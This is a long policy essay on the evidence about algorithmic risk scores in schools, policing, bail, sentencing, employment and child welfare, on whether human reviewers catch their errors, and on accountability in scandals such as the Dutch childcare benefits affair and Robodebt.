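More than half of American public high schools had some kind of early warning system by 2015. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials of these systems. The first involved 73 schools and about 38,000 students. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly fewer chronically absent students, but the systems had no effect on suspensions or low grades. The second trial covered 41 schools over two years and had similar results.

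Neither trial lasted long enough to follow students from the first warning to graduation. Perdomo and colleagues did this for Wisconsin, using records on more than 200,000 students from 2013 to 2021. The state calculates a dropout score for each public school student in grades 5 to 8 and puts it on a website where schools can look it up.

The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just above the cut-off for "high risk" with students just below it. The two groups are almost identical, so if more of the students above the cut-off graduate, the likely cause is the label and whatever the school did about it. The researchers estimate that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so it may have helped a fair number of students or none. The estimate applies only to students near the cut-off, and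 students at much higher risk might respond differently.

The scores ranked students well. About 97% of those rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those rated high-risk. But Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have chosen whom to help just as well without scoring individual students. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. A model that uses only facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income, selects a group of students who need help about as much as the group selected by the individual scores.

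This argument assumes that the help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. If tutoring mainly helped students who were failing one subject, a school would need to identify them. The researchers also warn against applying the result to places such as New York City, where rich and poor students may be distributed differently across schools.

### Chicago's list and New Jersey's bail reform

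In a 2013 test, the Chicago police gave local commanders the names of 426 people whom a model rated most at risk of involvement in gun violence, as attackers or victims. The commanders were supposed to take preventive action. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with people who had similar records but weren't on it. People on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, according to the study's main result as quoted in mathbabe's blog post *Chicago's “Heat List” predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (2016).

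Matching can't rule out differences between the groups that the records omit. If the police had unrecorded information that the people they listed were in unusual danger, the programme might have protected some of them without the effect showing up in the comparison. Still, CEBCP's *Individuals*, an entry in a database of policing research, rates the study as rigorous and finds no evidence of an effect.

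The list may have failed because of how the police used it rather than whom it named. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, contrasts the list with focused deterrence, in which police warn people at high risk directly and offer them social services. A review of two dozen evaluations found that most such programmes clearly reduced violence. Chicago still expanded its scoring, and by 2016, when the study appeared, more than 280,000 residents had scores high enough to attract police attention.

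New Jersey's results are better, but their cause is much harder to establish. According to the ACLU of New Jersey (2019), summarising a report by the state's courts, 6,000 fewer people were in jail awaiting trial in October 2018 than six years earlier. Released defendants missed court and committed new crimes at about the same rates as before the state's reform. But the reform took effect on 1 January 2017, more than four years into that six-year period, so some of the fall in jail numbers may have come before it.

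The original evaluation is Anderson, Redcross and colleagues' *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (2019), written for the research organisation MDRC. Law360's *NJ Bail Reform Sees Strides Despite Growing Pains* reports that it found a one-third fall in the number of people who spent ten or more days in jail, with no initial effect on the number booked into jail. Liu and colleagues cite the same researchers for a 67% fall in pretrial detention, which must be a different measure. The one-third figure is safer to use because it is clear what it measures.

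Both figures describe the whole reform, not just the PSA. Redcross called it "an ambitious package of reforms" that included the virtual elimination of money bail, according to The Press of Atlantic City's *Bail Reform Has Led to Fewer Arrests, People in Jail Pretrial*. Arnold Ventures, which developed the PSA and funded the evaluation, lists other measures that a state committee recommended, including a service to monitor released defendants and laws to bring cases to trial faster. Ending money bail would have freed many people who couldn't afford to pay, whether or not a judge saw a score. To isolate the effect of the PSA, researchers would need some courts that adopted everything except the scores, but the reform covered the whole state at once, so there were none.

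### How accurate the predictions are

Developers usually report accuracy as the AUC, which stands for "area under the curve". The curve is a graph that shows, for every possible cut-off, the share of true cases a tool catches against the share of other people it wrongly flags. There is a simpler way to understand the number. Pick one person at random who had the outcome and one who didn't, and call their scores S₁ and S₀. The AUC is the probability that the first score is higher, with ties counting as half:

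AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ × P(S₁ = S₀)

Suppose courts removed two children, who had scores of 18 and 9, and left three at home, who had scores of 12, 7 and 4. Pairing each removed child with each child who stayed makes six pairs. The child with 18 has the higher score in all three of her pairs, and the child with 9 has the higher score in two of his. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the removed child has the higher score, so here it is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5.

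The Colorado tool has an AUC of 0.76, slightly better than the 0.72 that Allegheny County measured for the AFST in 2019. Even so, a child with the worst possible score, 20, had only a 48% chance of being removed from home.

A single AUC also doesn't show how a tool performs at the cut-off that staff use. The Epic Sepsis Model flagged 18% of patients but caught only 33% of sepsis cases. Picking 18% of patients at random would have caught about 18% of cases, so the model did less than twice as well as chance. If 7 in 100 patients have sepsis, only about two of the 18 flagged have the disease, and doctors may stop paying attention to the alerts. Other sepsis tools seem to have done better, and Liu and colleagues cite a before-and-after comparison of one that indicated fewer deaths.

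Some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers used detailed data that social scientists had collected over 15 years to try to predict six outcomes, including a child's school grades and whether a family would be evicted. Their machine learning models did about as well as simple models that used a few facts chosen by experts.

*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) describes Bella, one of the children in that data. Her parents had finished high school and had steady jobs, and they married soon after she was born. Her mother remembered a happy childhood. By 15 Bella was fighting at school and struggling in class, and she eventually dropped out. When researchers interviewed families like hers, they learned that events the surveys had not covered were often crucial.

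Dropping out of school is more predictable than this, and Wisconsin's dropout scores rank students well by risk. Even so, seven in ten of the students rated high-risk graduated on time. The scores are accurate enough for offering all of those students extra tutoring, but not for any decision that treats a particular student as a future dropout.

### Risk and effect in the field

Several studies have checked whether the people at highest risk are also those who gain most from help, and the answer varies.

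American unemployment offices predict how long each claimant will stay on benefits and require those predicted to stay longest to use job services or training. In a 2003 study that Liu and colleagues describe, Black and colleagues examined one state's model, which was more accurate than other states' models. They found that a claimant's predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much they gained from the services. An office could therefore improve its predictions without helping claimants any more.

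By contrast, Zezulka and Genin report in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* that training programmes tended to help high-risk workers more in the Swiss data they had studied earlier. Giving those workers priority would have narrowed the gap between men's and women's chances of finding work without increasing long-term unemployment overall. An employment office can't tell from its risk scores alone which of these two situations it is in.

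For a time, Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, used a grid that recommended supervised release, in the form of electronic monitoring, for defendants whose PSA scores were above a threshold. Liu and colleagues estimated how much monitoring reduced missed court dates for different defendants. The average reduction was slightly larger at higher levels of risk, as the grid's designers might have hoped, but it was also larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic defendants at the same level of risk. A single risk threshold would therefore put some people on monitors that did little for them, while leaving out others for whom monitoring would have worked better. The estimates come from past court decisions, not an experiment, and Liu and colleagues don't consider them strong enough to settle policy.

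Two more studies make the same comparison for programmes that people usually welcome. Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied cash transfers. Charities and governments often choose recipients by predicting poverty from visible signs such as a thatched roof, but these signs don't show how much a family would gain from the money. Athey and colleagues (2025) studied reminders to students to complete financial aid applications, and also developed methods that combine risk and effect. Combining them makes sense here because a reminder doesn't help students who were certain to apply anyway or who have already left college.

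The Colorado trial suggests another reason why the people at highest risk can differ from those an intervention helps most. Among children with the highest score, the agency had already investigated 30% in the year before their report, so another visit may have added little. Teams with the tool didn't investigate high scorers more often than teams without it. The improvement seems to have come from teams making better choices about which families to investigate at every level of risk.

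Predicting who is at risk is sometimes enough to decide whom to help. In Los Angeles, researchers use records from several public services to predict who is about to become homeless, so that the county can offer them substantial cash help. If the money prevents homelessness for nearly everyone who gets it, the county doesn't need to predict separately who would benefit.

In most programmes, someone has to estimate the effect, and that takes far more data than estimating risk. The analyst has to compare people who got the help with others who didn't, and chance affects both groups. Suppose 1,000 people take part in a study and about 20% have the bad outcome:

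| What the analyst wants to know | People compared | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | All 1,000 together | ±2.5 points |
| The average effect of the help | 500 with help, 500 without | ±5 points |
| Whether the help works better for one half of the people than for the other | Four groups of 250 | ±10 points |

Targeting by effect requires the estimate in the last row, and few social programmes change outcomes by as much as ten points. The study would need about 16,000 people to bring the margin back down to 2.5 points. The result is also harder to check, because a developer can test a risk model by waiting to see what happens to people outside its training data, but can't observe what would have happened to the same people under the other decision.

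### When acting on a score changes the outcome

Institutions use scores to change what happens to people, and this can make an accurate model misleading. Zezulka and Genin give two examples, both simplified from real studies.

A hospital wants to know which pneumonia patients are likely to die, so that it can admit them and treat the others at home. Its model rates patients with asthma as low-risk because it learned from past cases, in which doctors sent these patients straight to intensive care and they did well. If doctors now trusted the score and sent patients with asthma home, more of them would die. The model correctly learned how these patients fared with intensive care, but the doctors need to know how they would fare without it.

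A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. According to Zezulka and Genin, workers in Switzerland at high risk of long-term unemployment were less likely to get places in the most effective training programmes, although they stood to gain the most. Earlier decisions about who got places therefore caused some of their long-term unemployment. Suppose an employment office builds a model from these records and decides not to pay for programmes for people with high risk scores because they seem unlikely to find work anyway. Those people get no training and stay unemployed, as the model predicted.

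The self-fulfilling error is harder to notice. A hospital will probably investigate if patients scored as low-risk start dying, but when people scored as likely to stay unemployed do stay unemployed, the model appears to the employment office to be working.

Accuracy alone can't determine which prediction an employment office should make when the prediction affects the outcome. Suppose a worker has a 70% risk of long-term unemployment without training and a 40% risk with it, and the office trains only people with predicted risks below 50%. If it predicts 70%, she gets no training and her risk is 70%, whereas if it predicts 40%, she gets training and her risk is 40%, so either prediction would be correct. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that it is always possible to predict such events accurately, however the predictions affect them,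 but also shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

Zezulka and Genin propose reporting both numbers, 70% without training and 40% with it. An official who wants to help the worst-off and one who wants to spend money efficiently could both use them. But the office would then need enough data to estimate the effect of training.

Limiting who sees the score is a simpler precaution that also helps. In the Colorado trial, only the team deciding whether to investigate could see it. Seeing a score of 20 before visiting might have made an investigator more likely to recommend removal, the outcome the score predicted.

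### What the results mean for each position

People who want to use scores where the scores improve outcomes can reasonably say that the Colorado county should keep its tool. They should also apply that standard to Wisconsin and Chicago. Wisconsin would have to show that individual scores raise graduation rates more than spending the money on the schools with the most dropouts. Chicago would have had to stop adding people to its list until it found an effective way to help them.

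The school results make Wang and colleagues' presumption against these systems look stronger. Wisconsin's scores ranked students well, but there is no clear evidence that they helped anyone, so an agency shouldn't take a vendor's accuracy figures as evidence of benefit. The Colorado trial shows that a developer can meet at least part of the burden of proof. Its results address the objection that accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions, but not the objection that families can't challenge their scores. Better results wouldn't change Amnesty International's case against the Chicago list, because Amnesty objects to treating people as suspects at all.

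Teams in the Colorado trial did better with the score than without it, and they were free to ignore it, which is encouraging for those who want a human to decide. The trial couldn't test whether software alone would have done as well, because letting it decide alone was neither legal nor practical. The trial also provides no evidence on the right to challenge. Families whom the agency decides not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them.

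Affected people should arguably help set the goal, because whether a tool appears to work can depend on the outcome chosen. The Colorado tool looks useful if success means fewer injuries, but it has no detectable benefit if success means fewer removals or repeat reports. Parents might also want to count the distress of an investigation, which hospital records don't include. Evidence can make some disputes about goals unnecessary. If the Swiss findings hold elsewhere, officials who care most about efficiency and those who care most about the worst-off should give training to many of the same people.

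None of these studies tested an AI agent, and even the evidence on recommendations is limited. The job programme pilot showed little about whether its suggestions were good, because caseworkers mostly ignored them. Neither supporters nor opponents of making rules before agents arrive can therefore use these results to show whether agents would be safe. An agent that chooses who gets training, and then learns from what happens to them, could produce the same self-fulfilling records as the employment office, but much faster. The results do suggest two rules that a legislature could adopt now. It could require agencies to judge an agent by records the agent has no part in creating, as Grimon and Mills did with hospital visits, and to leave a random share of cases to staff for comparison.

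## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

Requirements for human oversight, such as Article 14 of the AI Act, assume that a person who can overrule a system will notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this with judges, caseworkers and child welfare screeners. Reviewers caught errors in some places but not others, and they often overrode a system for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

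### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Agencies that want to show their staff are in charge often cite the override rate, the share of recommendations that staff reject, but this rate counts good and bad overrides alike.

Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. If staff accept them all, they make 20 errors. Three offices review the same recommendations.

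| Office | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 20 | 12 of 80 | 30% | 2 + 12 = 14 |
| 2 | 2 of 20 | 28 of 80 | 30% | 18 + 28 = 46 |
| 3 | 6 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 6% | 14 + 0 = 14 |

Offices 1 and 2 override the system at the same rate, but review helps in one and does great harm in the other. Office 3 rarely overrides the system and does as well as Office 1.

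Let q be the share of advice that is wrong, c the share of wrong advice that reviewers override, and f the share of right advice that they override. Then

error rate after review = q × (1 − c) + (1 − q) × f

Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that reviewers accept (1 − c), and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they override (f). If q is the share of the system's advice that is wrong, review reduces errors only when q × c is greater than (1 − q) × f, so more than half of the overrides have to be correct. This gets harder as the system improves. If only 5% of its advice is wrong and reviewers catch half of that, they add more errors than they remove once they override more than about 2.6% of the right advice.

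The formula treats all errors as equally bad and assumes that someone can tell which advice was wrong. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows why the second assumption is hard to meet. Some defendants would be arrested again with or without cash bail, which requires a deposit before release, and for others bail could even cause a new arrest. A judge who rejects a release recommendation because she expects a new arrest may therefore be right about the risk but still not prevent the arrest.

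### One tool, two sets of judges

In randomised trials of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, and four Utah counties, judges saw the scores and the recommendation for some defendants but not for others. The Dane County trial assigned cases over 30 months from 2017 to 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). The table's Utah figures come from Imai and colleagues. Its Dane County figures come from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, and are based on interim data.

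| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| First-arrest cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Tool favoured release without cash bail* | 64% | 66% |
| Judges chose release without cash bail* | 75% | 18% |
| Judges agreed with the tool when they couldn't see its advice | 70% | 42% |
| Judges agreed with the tool when they could see its advice | 76% | 48% |

*Cases in which judges didn't see the advice.

The tool recommended release for about two thirds of defendants in both Dane County and Utah, but judges were more lenient than the tool in Dane County and far harsher in Utah. Utah judges set cash bail in 72% of the cases where they saw a recommendation to release the defendant without it.

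Seeing the advice raised agreement by only about six percentage points in each place, so most of the agreement in Dane County wasn't deference to the tool.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked whether the Dane County judges made fewer errors with the advice. They counted two kinds of error: releasing someone who then misses court or has a new arrest, and setting cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble without it. Court records show the first kind, but nobody can observe the second directly. Random assignment still lets the researchers compare how often the second occurs, because the share of people who would cause no trouble if released must be about the same with and without the tool. If judges release 60 such people per 100 defendants with the tool and 58 without it, the tool must have prevented two unnecessary bail decisions per 100.

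The judges' overall error rate didn't change when they saw the recommendations. The tool alone would have done worse than the judges at handling the risks of missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because it would have set bail for too many people who didn't need it. The team also found that a large language model would have made worse decisions than the judges.

These results are good evidence against letting the PSA's recommendations decide bail in Dane County, but weaker evidence about the quality of its predictions, because the recommendations also depend on where local officials set the cut-offs. The measure also favours leniency, since most defendants cause no trouble. Only about 5% had a new arrest for violence, so a court that never set cash bail would look very accurate on that outcome. A county that considers a violent crime much worse than a needless bail decision would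 need to weight the errors differently.

In Utah, the raw figures suggest that the tool detected some risk that judges missed or chose to accept. Among people released by judges without the tool, 17.4% of those it would have advised against releasing were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% of those it would have advised releasing. This doesn't show that cash bail would have prevented those arrests.

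The results may also depend on who the judges were. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* uses the Dane County data to simulate other judges and examine how their biases would change the tool's measured effect. A county with different judges would need its own trial.

### Kentucky judges and the fear of blame

Reviewers may follow advice because doing so protects them, whether or not the advice is right. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found evidence of this in Kentucky, where the state introduced recommendations without changing the underlying predictions.

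Before June 2011, a court employee described each new case to a judge by phone and could mention whether the defendant's score was low, moderate or high. The judge then decided on bail within a few minutes. A new law recommended no money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score and made no recommendation for high scores. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

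The recommendation appears to have done more than convey information, because judges already had the risk level and still changed their decisions. The share of decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, among defendants with low or moderate scores, with no similar rise among those with high scores.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase could come from judges who had ignored it before. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, she estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with no risk factors who faced only misdemeanour charges, even though judges could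 easily have identified these people as low-risk without a score.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. The results fit this theory but don't prove it. If it is correct, a recommendation to detain would also pressure judges, since releasing the defendant would expose them to more blame than it would without a recommendation.

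Albright's 2024 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* also compared defendants by race, using 142,089 cases. The new recommendation increased lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards the rates differed by about 10 points, although the recommendation was the same for both groups.

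Most of this gap came from differences between judges. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. When Albright's analysis accounted for differences in how each judge responded, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. A reviewer checking one judge's overrides might therefore find no sign of bias, even though overrides across the state left Black defendants worse off than white defendants with the same score. It is unclear why some judges responded less. The link with the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural.

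The change in bail decisions also had a limited effect on who got out of jail. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose 4 points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. Money bail does not always lead to detention, because some defendants can pay it.

### Virginia judges and young defendants

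Reviewers may also override a recommendation because their goal differs from the system's. In July 2002, Virginia began using a risk score statewide in sentencing for drug, larceny and fraud offences. The state wanted to keep the 25% of eligible offenders with the lowest scores out of prison or jail, or at least to shorten their time there. If an offender scored below the cut-off, the judge's cover sheet had a ticked box recommending "alternative punishment".

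Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) compared offenders just below and just above the cut-off for being recommended an alternative punishment. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore had some influence, but fewer than half of the people it covered received an alternative punishment. Prosecutors share responsibility for this, because most of these cases end in a guilty plea and they often negotiate the sentence with the defence.

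In many of the departures, judges were more lenient with young offenders than the system recommended. Young offenders tend to have high scores because age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Introducing the score made young offenders 4 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail, relative to older ones. In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points.

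Many of these lenient decisions would count as under-reliance if measured by predictive accuracy. But a judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he is less to blame than a 40-year-old. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that the departures suggest judges had other objectives. It also finds that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall while lengthening sentences for young people. Virginia would have to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable before it could say which overrides were mistakes.

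In the courts that responded most to the score, racial disparities in sentencing grew. This happened partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges used their discretion to be more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

Virginia has a separate tool for sex offenders, which can only recommend a longer maximum sentence. Yet sentences fell on average after Virginia introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from criticism if they chose a lighter sentence, much as Albright thinks the recommendation did in Kentucky. If so, reviewers may use a system's output to justify decisions that its designers never intended.

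### Caseworkers and recommended job programmes

The judges in these studies chose between a few familiar options. A system that recommends one of several programmes is harder to review, because the reviewer has to consider what each programme would do for the person.

The job programme pilot that Liu and colleagues describe tested software that predicted how each unemployed person would fare in each available programme and suggested the best one. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner ran the pilot in Swiss employment offices and published the results in 2009. They randomly gave half of the caseworkers access to the suggestions. These caseworkers remained free to choose and largely ignored the suggestions.

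The caseworkers may have been wrong to ignore so many of the suggestions, or they may have had good reasons to distrust them. An office could find out by asking caseworkers to follow the suggestion in a random share of cases unless they recorded a specific objection.

The contrast with Kentucky suggests that a recommendation has more influence when officials gain something by following it. Kentucky judges got some protection from blame, while Swiss caseworkers who switched programmes on the software's advice gained little. The researchers concluded that caseworkers would need stronger incentives to use such a system. But those incentives would also discourage caseworkers from rejecting bad suggestions, so an agency should have evidence that the suggestions are good before it rewards compliance.

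### Screeners who saw the wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County. After the county introduced the AFST, the software miscalculated some of its inputs, so call screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later worked out the correct scores. Their 2020 paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, reports that screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

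The screeners didn't know about the fault, so they must have relied on other information, such as the caller's allegations. A low score would look odd beside a report of serious violence. Software acting alone would have followed every wrong score.

A miscalculated score is one of the easier errors to notice, however, because it conflicts with the facts of the case. A badly chosen proxy can produce scores that each look reasonable on their own. The doctors who reviewed ImpactPro's selections, for example, corrected only a small part of the effect of using cost as a proxy. Screeners who can tell that a score doesn't fit a family may have no way to notice that the tool is predicting the wrong outcome for every family.

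### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 such policies. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them, such as judging an algorithm's accuracy and knowing when to override it. He argues that the policies therefore make flawed tools seem acceptable. A legislature that would never allow a faulty system to decide alone may allow it if a human reviews its decisions, even if the reviewer rarely catches the faults. The agency and the vendor can then blame the reviewer for the system's errors.

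Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and provide evidence that its planned human review works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

The Allegheny study and others show that people are sometimes quite good at reviewing scores. This is a serious challenge to the first step of his argument. Judges in Dane County did better than the tool alone would have done, and child welfare teams in Colorado, who could ignore their scores, made better decisions when they had them.

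But these findings don't weaken Green's proposal much. Another agency couldn't use them to tell whether its own staff would catch errors, and in Dane County the tool didn't make the judges any more accurate. Under Green's rule, Allegheny County could submit its evidence and possibly get approval, while an agency with only a written promise of oversight could not. The more practical objection is that a small county may be unable to afford a convincing test. Requiring proof could then leave it with unaided decisions, which nobody has tested either.

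### Designs for better review

A county could test its screeners at little expense by giving them 200 closed files, 40 of them with deliberately altered scores, and recording which recommendations they override. If they override 30 of the 40 altered ones, then c, the share of errors they catch, is 75%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The other 160 files give an estimate of f, the share of correct recommendations they override, provided that the recommendations in those files were right. Screeners may be more alert during a test than in ordinary work, so the test probably overstates c. If they do poorly even in the test, the office shouldn't rely on them to catch errors.

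An agency can also ask reviewers to make a provisional decision before they see the score. This requires them to look at the case first and records what they would have done without the system. The agency can then count how often the score changed a decision, which an override rate doesn't show.

Laboratory evidence gives some support to having reviewers record their own answer before they see the score. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting a computer's advice. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simply adding explanations did. However, participants disliked the most effective designs the most, and they weren't officials making real decisions. Busy staff might enter a token first answer just to reach the score. Giving a first answer can also make people stubborn, so an agency should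 check whether staff start relying on the system too little.

A court could also show the advice only in the kinds of cases where it helps. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed a method for identifying these from trial data. They also describe a cautious rule that tells a human to simply follow a system only if the system would do better than the human even under the worst assumptions consistent with the data. A court would need a large trial to apply either approach to small groups of defendants.

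None of the officials in these field studies received advice from a language model. A points-based tool such as the PSA shows the few facts behind its score, so a judge can check them quickly. A language model can write a fluent case for its recommendation, which might help a reviewer find a mistake or might make a bad recommendation more convincing. Agencies should test which of these happens before they rely on reviewers to catch a language model's errors. Planted errors would work here too, such as a false statement about a claimant's income in an otherwise accurate summary.

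### When review helped

No trial has varied the conditions of review one at a time, so the only evidence on why review succeeds comes from comparing places that differ in many ways. Four conditions seem to matter.

Reviewers need time to catch errors. Colorado's teams discussed each report together, whereas Kentucky's judges had a few minutes on the phone. A short call leaves little chance to find out why a score looks wrong. An agency that expects a system to save staff time may cut the time reviewers need.

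Reviewers also need information the system doesn't have. Judges in Dane County read a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Utah's judges also had the officer's account, but they made the first decision from paper files and heard from neither side. A reviewer who sees only the score and the facts used to calculate it can correct the arithmetic but has little basis for judging the person differently.

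Reviewers also need the authority to override the system's advice, though this doesn't guarantee good decisions. Allegheny's screeners could override a wrong score, even though they needed approval. In Kentucky, judges could override the advice with only a few words, and the racial gap grew. If an agency asked for a short written reason, it could look for patterns across judges without making overrides too difficult.

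Feedback is the condition these institutions are least likely to meet. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a judge sees only the mistakes she makes by being lenient. She hears about the defendant who commits a crime after release, but never learns that someone she kept in jail would have come to court. That could push her towards harsher decisions even if she reads each file carefully. A court could partly correct this by regularly showing her what happened to similar defendants whom other judges released.

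## Who answers when a scored person is wronged

When a system makes a mistake and the reviewer misses it, the person harmed may want an explanation, may want someone punished, and will probably want their money, job or place on the programme back. People call all of this "accountability", but the person who can explain the mistake is often not the one who deserves punishment or the one who can afford to pay compensation.

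### Explaining, sanctioning and repairing

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for systems built on language models, starts from Mark Bovens's definition of public accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament or regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A county's claim to be accountable for its screening tool therefore means little unless the county specifies which body it answers to, by what standard, and what that body can do about it.

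Bovens's definition of accountability covers explanation and sanction. Repairing the harm has to be considered separately, because a sanction may do nothing for the victim. A fine, for example, usually goes to the treasury. A compensation fund can pay victims without anyone finding out who was at fault.

Each duty also suits a different party. Only someone who knows how the system worked, often the developer, can explain it. Sanctioning someone is fair only if they could have acted differently. Repair mainly requires money and the power to reverse the decision, so an agency can owe it even if none of its staff did anything wrong.

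### Four places to put the blame

Responsibility for one decision is usually spread over at least four parties, and each can truthfully point to another.

| Party | What it decides | Where it can point |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | The programme's purpose, and the penalties | The agency chose the software |
| Agency | The contract, the cut-offs, the staffing | The law demanded results, and the developer built the model |
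| Developer | The data, the proxy, the default settings | The agency configured the tool and made the decision |
| Official | Whether to approve the step | She had a score, a default and a few minutes |

The official is the easiest to blame, since her name is on the file. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has called this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to a failure absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

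One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light seemed to show that it was closed. The light showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close the valve. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had misread a display that other people had designed.

Green described the same problem when he warned that agencies can blame reviewers for a system's errors. Blaming a reviewer is reasonable if the error was visible in the file and she had a real chance to act on it. If the error came from a bad proxy or a faulty update, the people who chose the proxy or shipped the update should answer for it.

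Elish's idea only partly fits the two best-documented scandals, because in both, the first people blamed were those the system had wronged.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a childcare allowance, which the tax administration used to pay in advance and check later. From 2013 it used a risk classification model, trained on past applications, to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International's 2021 investigation of the scandal found that these officials got no information about why the model had given a particular family a high score.

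The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax administration had also kept the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens on file without needing it, and had used nationality in searches for organised fraud.

The model influenced whom officials checked, but the law and its interpretation made the checks ruinous. If a parent couldn't document a small part of her own contribution, officials demanded the whole year's allowance back, so a mistake of a few hundred euros could become a debt of tens of thousands. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents whose childcare agency was under suspicion. Many victims came to their attention that way rather than through the model. Removing nationality from the model would have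 made the selection fairer, but the parents it selected would still have faced the same demands.

After a much-publicised case of organised benefit fraud in 2013, ministers and parliament set the goal of making the tax administration tougher. The law they had passed contained no general exception for hardship.

Several people and institutions had a chance to stop it. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, advised in a memo that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow the advice. That August, a report by the National Ombudsman also recommended compensating the same parents. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. The parliamentary inquiry's December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticised parliament, ministers, the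 tax administration and the courts.

The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its use of nationality, so one part of the state paid another. Parents whom the government recognises as victims are entitled to at least €30,000 and can claim more if they lost more, though many have waited years for a final decision.

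Estimates of the number of victims vary by source and date. The Ombudsman's 2017 report concerned 232 families who used one childcare agency. By the time of the parliamentary inquiry, a common estimate was 26,000 parents, and Wang and colleagues put it at about 30,000. Roughly 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government has accepted more than 40,000 of them. The later figures are larger partly because the compensation scheme covers more kinds of mistreatment, so they aren't limited to families wronged by the risk model.

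### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a fixed rule rather than making predictions with machine learning. Its computers compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice with no human oversight, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*.

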